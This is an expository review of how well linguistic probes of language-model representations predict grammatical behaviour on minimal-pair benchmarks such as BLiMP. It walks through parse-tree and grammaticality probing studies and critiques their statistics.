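Interventions such as amnesic probing change a model's vectors to see whether its predictions get worse. A simpler check is to compare a model's probe scores with its behaviour. If a probe measures how well a model has learned grammar, models with higher probe scores should be better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

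### What BLiMP tests

*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2020) has become the standard behavioural test for English. It has 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs. Each set, called a paradigm, isolates one contrast, such as "Many girls insulted themselves" versus "Many girls insulted herself". Linguists wrote templates for the sentences, and a program filled in the words. Human judges agreed with 96.4% of the labels. The paper groups the paradigms into 12 phenomena. Others count 13 because they treat the paradigms on whether a verb's subject must be a living thing as a separate phenomenon.

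As in other minimal-pair tests, a model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, and random guessing would score 50%. An encoder such as RoBERTa doesn't assign a probability to a whole sentence, so researchers hide each token in turn and add up the log-probabilities the model gives to the hidden tokens.

Like Holmes, BLiMP covers grammar in detail, but it uses no classifier, so its scores can't come from a classifier learning the task by itself. It also separates phenomena clearly. The best models of 2020 were reliable on agreement but struggled with polarity items (words like "ever") and with "islands", phrases that a question word can't be moved out of (as in the ungrammatical "What did Helen eat bread and?").

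*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) argues that the templates often produce implausible sentences with little variety in structure. For *RuBLiMP* (2024), a Russian counterpart, annotators had to reject any pair that was implausible, contained two grammatical sentences or differed in more than one feature.

The main limit of minimal-pair tests, which better sentences wouldn't remove, is that every test needs an unacceptable partner one small change away. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" are both acceptable, so preferring one doesn't show whether a model represents who bit whom. "Helen told Anna that she had won" has two acceptable readings and no unacceptable partner. Tree depth and most relations between sentences don't fit the format either. Probing tasks can cover all of these because they use labels instead of preferences.

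Minimal pairs can also make a phenomenon look easier than it is. Several models match or beat people on BLiMP's ellipsis paradigms, but Graichen and colleagues point out that these paradigms cover only certain cases of omitted noun phrases, where errors may be easy to spot.

### Minimal pairs in other languages

*MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to 101 languages, with more than 128,000 pairs generated automatically from treebanks and lists of inflected words. Its main finding is that language models still do poorly in languages with little available text.

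To cover many languages, MultiBLiMP tests only two types of subject-verb agreement. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) calls the benchmark "fairly simple", since models with just 125 million parameters average 95.8% across European languages. *BLiMPPI* (2026) adds harder pairs that test polarity items. Six models averaged 87.5% on its Greek pairs, compared with 98.6% on MultiBLiMP's.

Its datasets are small, though, and one model can distort an average. The 9-billion-parameter model EuroLLM got only 6.4% of the 47 Icelandic pairs right. A score so far below 50% suggests that it consistently favoured the wrong word for some reason other than grammar. Leaving EuroLLM out shrinks the gap between the two Icelandic averages from 19.7 points to 11.4.

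Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Polishing Every Facet of the GEM*, tested 27 models on KoGEM, a benchmark of 1,524 multiple-choice questions on Korean grammar. The questions come from school-leaving and civil service exams and are sorted into 16 subcategories. The models averaged 40.2%, against 63.0% for people. Only OpenAI's o1-preview beat the human average, with 81.0%. The models did worst on phonology, where they averaged 31.3% and people averaged 66.7%. Kim and colleagues suggest that people can recall how a word sounds, while the models had learned only from text.

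The newest of these models date from early 2025, so the measured gap between models and people is out of date. The benchmark is still a useful contrast with BLiMP because its questions test explicit knowledge about grammar. A native speaker can use a sound change correctly and still be unable to answer an exam question about it.

### Parse-tree probes and BLiMP

In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of whether probe scores predict behaviour. They trained probes on 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters (21 decoders, seven encoders and four encoder-decoders) and checked whether the scores predicted accuracy on BLiMP.

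Their probes recover dependency trees. In the tree for the BLiMP sentence "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", "prints" depends directly on the verb "aggravate", and "vase" depends on "prints". So "prints" is one link from the verb and "vase" is two, even though "vase" is right next to the verb in the sentence.

The structural probe multiplies each word's vector h by a matrix B. Training adjusts B until the squared distance between two words matches the number of links d between them in the tree:

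‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ dᵢⱼ

To get a tree from these distances, the researchers connect all the words so that the total distance is as small as possible. The score is the share of links that are correct, ignoring their direction. The example has seven words and six links, so a probe that finds four of them scores 67%.

A second version, the orthogonal structural probe, replaces B with a rotation followed by a separate rescaling of each dimension. A third, the head-word probe, predicts which word each word depends on, so it must also get the direction of each dependency right. The researchers trained all three on about 40,000 newspaper sentences labelled by a parser. For each model, they used the layer where the probe worked best, usually in the first half of the network.

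Good vectors might raise both the probe's score and BLiMP accuracy for reasons unrelated to syntax. To check for this, Agarwal and colleagues added a control probe that predicts how far apart the GloVe vectors of two words with the same part of speech are. Since GloVe gives a word the same vector in every sentence, this task requires no information about sentence structure.

They then fitted a straight line through the 32 models:

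BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × probe score + error

The table shows the results for all of BLiMP. The control probe appears twice because the structural and head-word probes worked best at different layers. Adjusted R² is the share of variation in BLiMP accuracy that the line explains, corrected for the fit expected by chance. This correction can make it negative.

| Probe | Slope β₁ | p-value | Adjusted R² |
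|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal structural | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |
| Control, structural probe's layers | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.032 |
| Control, head-word probe's layers | 0.043 | 0.031 | 0.117 |

In the first row, a structural probe score ten points higher predicts a BLiMP score only 1.3 points higher, and this small effect could be due to chance. Only the control probe, which has nothing to do with syntax, gives a significant result.

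The researchers also ran a separate regression for each of the 13 phenomena and corrected the p-values for the number of tests. Only anaphor agreement, which involves words like "themselves" and "herself", gave a significant result, for the structural probe (p = 0.019, adjusted R² = 0.268) and the orthogonal probe (p = 0.002, adjusted R² = 0.364) but not the head-word probe. Agarwal and colleagues distrust this finding because the control probe predicted accuracy on irregular verb forms about as well (p = 0.009, adjusted R² = 0.299), for no obvious reason. On subject-verb agreement, where identifying the subject should help most, all three slopes were negative, but none was significant.

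In a finer test, the researchers checked single links between words. In the example above, the link between "prints" and "aggravate", which they called the critical edge, determines the right verb form. They used four difficult paradigms, two on subject-verb agreement and two on the link between a question word and its verb. For each sentence pair, they recorded whether the structural probe found the critical edge and whether the model scored the right sentence higher. In three of the four paradigms, the two outcomes matched in only 40% to 60% of pairs for most models.

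Unrelated outcomes would often match at about that rate. If a model gets half the pairs right regardless of what the probe finds, the match rate is 50%. But related outcomes can also have a low match rate. Suppose the probe finds the edge in 90% of pairs and the model gets 50% right. The two can match in at most 60% of pairs, even if the model fails every time the probe does. A more informative comparison would be between the model's accuracy on pairs where the probe found the edge and its accuracy on the rest.

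The last test makes a similar comparison using whole trees. For each model and paradigm, the researchers compared the probe's scores on sentences from pairs the model got right with those on sentences from pairs it got wrong. In 41 of the 67 paradigms, no model had significantly higher probe scores for the pairs it got right. At least five models did in only eight paradigms.

### How much the negative result covers

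Agarwal and colleagues conclude that recovering syntax with linear probes "does not at all predict" performance on targeted tests. Their 32 data points are too few to support so strong a claim. The structural probe's result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.07 to 0.57. If the true correlation were 0.3, a study of this size would detect it only about four times in ten.

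The tests on single phenomena are even stricter, because after the correction the strongest correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be significant. Binding (the rules for what a pronoun can refer to) and polarity items came close, at around 0.45. But ellipsis had a correlation of about −0.45, so the near misses don't show a consistent pattern.

The set of models is also less varied than it looks, because twelve of them come from just three families, with four versions each of GPT-2, Pythia and T5. Three more are ELECTRA discriminators, which learned to spot replaced words instead of predicting words, so it is unclear how their BLiMP scores compare with the others'.

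A narrow range of scores also weakens correlations. Agarwal and colleagues note that BLiMP accuracy varies too little across models for the head-word probe to predict it. If the correlation across a wide variety of models were 0.5, the expected correlation in a sample with half the spread in scores would be only about 0.28, which happens to match the structural probe's result. This doesn't show that the true figure is 0.5, but a study that included much weaker models could find a different correlation.

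The result also may not hold for SentEval. Its TreeDepth and TopConst tasks are most similar to these probes, but they use one vector for the whole sentence, and the study included nothing like Tense, SubjNum or BShift. A fairer test of SentEval would compare SubjNum scores with accuracy on subject-verb agreement, since both depend on whether the subject is singular or plural.

Even so, the study by Agarwal and colleagues improves on the comparison in Holmes. It used sentence probabilities, the standard measure for BLiMP, whereas Holmes compared probe scores with prompted answers that were mostly below chance. Anyone who wants to use a parse-tree probe's score as a proxy for grammatical ability now needs evidence to justify doing so.

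### Success rates across the literature

In their review, Graichen and colleagues coded the published outcomes of 147 probing studies. Of these studies, 85% reported recovering syntactic information from a model's vectors. The outcomes differed little from one phenomenon to another.

Behavioural results differ much more between phenomena. The review collected 368 BLiMP scores for individual phenomena. The median was above 85% for every kind of agreement but below 75% for binding, argument structure, polarity items, quantifiers, islands, and control and raising (which concern the understood subject of a verb, such as "leave" in "Helen wants to leave"). Another 1,557 scores, covering 113 languages, showed a similar but less clear pattern, with parts of speech and agreement easier than average and negation, polarity items and argument structure harder. Accuracy also rose by about seven points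 with each step up a five-level scale of digital support for a language.

Graichen and colleagues see this mismatch as further evidence that successful probing doesn't reliably measure the quality of a model's syntactic representations or whether the model uses them. But the comparison is uneven, because the behavioural data are accuracies, whereas each probing study is coded only as a success, a failure or a mixed result. A probe that is 75% accurate and one that is 98% accurate can both count as successes, so the coding could hide real differences between phenomena. Researchers are also more likely to publish a probe that works, as the review acknowledges. The 85% is therefore good evidence that probes usually find some syntactic information, but weak evidence that they find every phenomenon equally well.

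### Probing for grammaticality itself

Instead of a tree or a tense, a probe can predict whether a sentence is grammatical, which is the same distinction that BLiMP tests.

He, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, trained such probes directly on minimal pairs. The probes averaged 97% on BLiMP's syntactic paradigms. The same models averaged 56.1% when asked which of two sentences was better English, and comparing sentence probabilities gave scores between the two. The researchers interpret the probe scores as competence and the other two as performance.

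As in Holmes, the probe had the advantage of training on examples of the same errors. The researchers tried to correct for what a probe can learn on its own by training another on random vectors, with one fixed vector per sentence. But a new sentence's random vector carries no information about its label, so that probe should score about 50%, and their formula then leaves the original score unchanged.

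A better safeguard is to train the probe on one kind of data and test it on another. Two studies from 2026 do this.

In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to tell sentences from damaged copies of them, without using linguists' examples. They took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and old books and damaged a copy of each by inserting one to five random words, deleting one to five, or shuffling five neighbouring ones. Deletion turned "What is his usual food, Nelly?" into "What his , Nelly?", for example. The probe's input was the vector of the last token. They chose the layer using held-out sentences of the same kind, and middle layers generally worked best.

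The probe transferred to BLiMP, whose errors are far subtler. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which Llama-3.1-8B gave the acceptable sentence a higher probability, and the percentage in which the probe gave it a higher score.

| Phenomenon | Sentence probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Anaphor agreement | 98 | 96 |
| Irregular forms | 92 | 97 |
| Determiner-noun agreement | 91 | 98 |
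| Ellipsis | 86 | 78 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 82 | 94 |
| Binding | 81 | 84 |
| Control and raising | 79 | 80 |
| Quantifiers | 75 | 75 |
| Question words and gaps | 73 | 83 |
| Argument structure | 72 | 82 |
| Islands | 70 | 74 |
| Polarity items | 68 | 80 |

The probe matched or beat sentence probability on all but two phenomena. For the sentence-probability baseline, Wang and colleagues divided each sentence's log-probability by its length because this worked better for them. BLiMP's usual scoring doesn't divide by length.

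The probe's advantage was larger when the sentences weren't in pairs. Across the six models tested, a randomly chosen acceptable sentence from BLiMP had a 58% to 62% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen unacceptable one when scored by the model's probabilities, and a 71% to 79% chance when scored by the probe. The probes also did better on CoLA, a collection of single sentences with acceptability labels.

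On pairs that differ in plausibility, however, such as an actor winning an award or a battle, probability did better than the probe. This suggests that the probe doesn't detect every kind of oddness. Probes trained on English also worked to some extent in Swedish, Dutch, Italian, Russian, Japanese and Chinese. For Gemma-2-9B, the unpaired measure was 83% with the probe and 66% with probability in Swedish, and 67% and 58% in Chinese. But on Dutch minimal pairs, probability did better for all four models tested.

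Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used an even simpler probe on 25 decoders with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They averaged the vectors of the grammatical sentences, did the same for the ungrammatical ones, and took the difference:

θ = μ(grammatical) − μ(ungrammatical)

The probe centres the vectors and classifies a sentence x as grammatical if θ·x is above zero. Mean projection removes this same direction, θ, to erase a two-class property. The probe has no other weights to fit, so it has little capacity to learn the task by itself.

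Li and Kim fitted the probe on example sentences from linguistics articles and a syntax textbook, then tested it on BLiMP. They counted it as successful on a paradigm if its accuracy exceeded that of probes fitted on shuffled labels significantly and by at least five percentage points. The share of BLiMP's 67 paradigms on which the probe succeeded ranged from 13% for the smallest Pythia model to 94% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3.

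They also fitted probes on one BLiMP paradigm and tested them on another, for all combinations of 40 paradigms. Leaving out the combinations within a single phenomenon lowered the success rate by only 2.2 points on average. A probe fitted on agreement errors can therefore often detect errors of different kinds. The probes correctly detected no error at the word just before it, where both sentences could still continue grammatically.

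An accuracy of about 55% can count as a success, so the success rates make the probes sound more accurate than they are. In the five models with the strongest results, average accuracy on English was 66.6%. Wang and colleagues did better by training a classifier and choosing which layer to probe, whereas Li and Kim always used the last layer. Transfer between languages depended heavily on the model. Using probes fitted on English instead of the language being tested made little difference for Llama, but success rates fell sharply for Qwen3-4B and an older OLMo.

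### Grammaticality and sentence probability

Wang and colleagues found rank correlations between grammaticality probe scores and the model's log-probabilities of only 0.23 to 0.31 on BLiMP and 0.34 to 0.47 on CoLA. These low correlations suggest that the probe does more than reproduce the model's probabilities, which are usually lower for ungrammatical sentences. Giving the probe the log-probability as an extra input brought no consistent improvement.

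The weak correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. Probability also reflects topic and word choice, so it would correlate weakly with any good measure of grammaticality across unrelated sentences. A better test would be whether the difference in probability within each pair correlates with the difference in probe score. The vectors also contain much of the information about probability, since another linear probe could explain 51% to 68% of the variation in log-probability from the last token's vector. The grammaticality probe already had access to that information, so the extra input may have added nothing new.

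Li and Kim tested the question more directly by reversing the usual relationship between grammaticality and probability. They fitted probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, taking the extreme fifth of each. A probe that relied on probability would learn the wrong rule from this data and fail on ordinary sentences. No model's average accuracy fell by more than 3.2 points. This is the best evidence so far that the vectors carry information about grammaticality beyond probability.

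They made a similar check for other kinds of oddness. Probes fitted on datasets about plausibility, truth and how vivid a sentence is succeeded on only 11.5% of the grammaticality tests, compared with 55.9% for probes fitted on grammaticality itself. The signals overlap a little, but most of the grammaticality signal is separate.

### How the findings fit together

Part of the explanation is that the probes predict different things. "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina" has the same dependency tree as the version with "aggravates", so a perfect parse-tree probe would give the same answer for both. To score the grammatical sentence higher, a model also has to represent "prints" as plural and apply the agreement rule. If most models represent the tree well enough, the differences in their BLiMP scores will come from these other steps, which the parse-tree probe doesn't measure. A grammaticality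 probe can benefit from every step, because its label depends on all of them.

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether models with better probe scores also behave better, while the 2026 studies mainly tested whether a probe can separate good sentences from bad ones within a single model. A probe can do this in every model even if the models with better scores don't behave better.

The results from Wang and colleagues allow both comparisons. Within Llama-3.1-8B, phenomena that are easy by probability tend to be easy for the probe too, with a rank correlation of about 0.69 between the two columns in the table above. This match is much closer than the review's success rates suggested. Across the six models, however, those with higher accuracy by probability tend to have lower probe accuracy. The next table gives paired accuracy on BLiMP in per cent, using the midpoints of the published confidence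 intervals.

| Model | Sentence probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 79.5 | 80.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 79 | 84 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78 | 84.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 77.5 | 85 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 75 | 86.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 75 | 88 |

Across the six models in the table, probe scores fall as probability scores rise. Six models from three families, with less than five points between the best and worst probability scores, are too few to establish a real trade-off. But the table does show that a grammaticality probe can work well in every model and still be a poor guide to which model behaves best. Li and Kim, whose models vary far more in size, found that the probe scored up to 13.4 points below probability in small models and up to 6.9 points above it in large ones. They suggest that some grammatical information in the vectors never reaches the model's output probabilities.

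A study that ran both grammaticality probes and parse-tree probes on the same models could separate these explanations. It would need models that vary widely in ability, such as versions of one model saved at different points in training, and it would have to control for model size. If only the grammaticality probes predicted BLiMP accuracy, the choice of label would explain the conflict. If neither kind did, the problem would lie in using probes to compare models at all.

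The link between how models represent sentence structure and how they represent grammaticality is also untested. In many linguistic theories, a sentence is ungrammatical because it has no valid structure. Li and Kim propose checking whether parse-tree probes fail on the sentences that a model's vectors mark as ungrammatical. They would then test for a causal link by changing what the vectors encode about structure and seeing whether this moves the sentence across the boundary between grammatical and ungrammatical.
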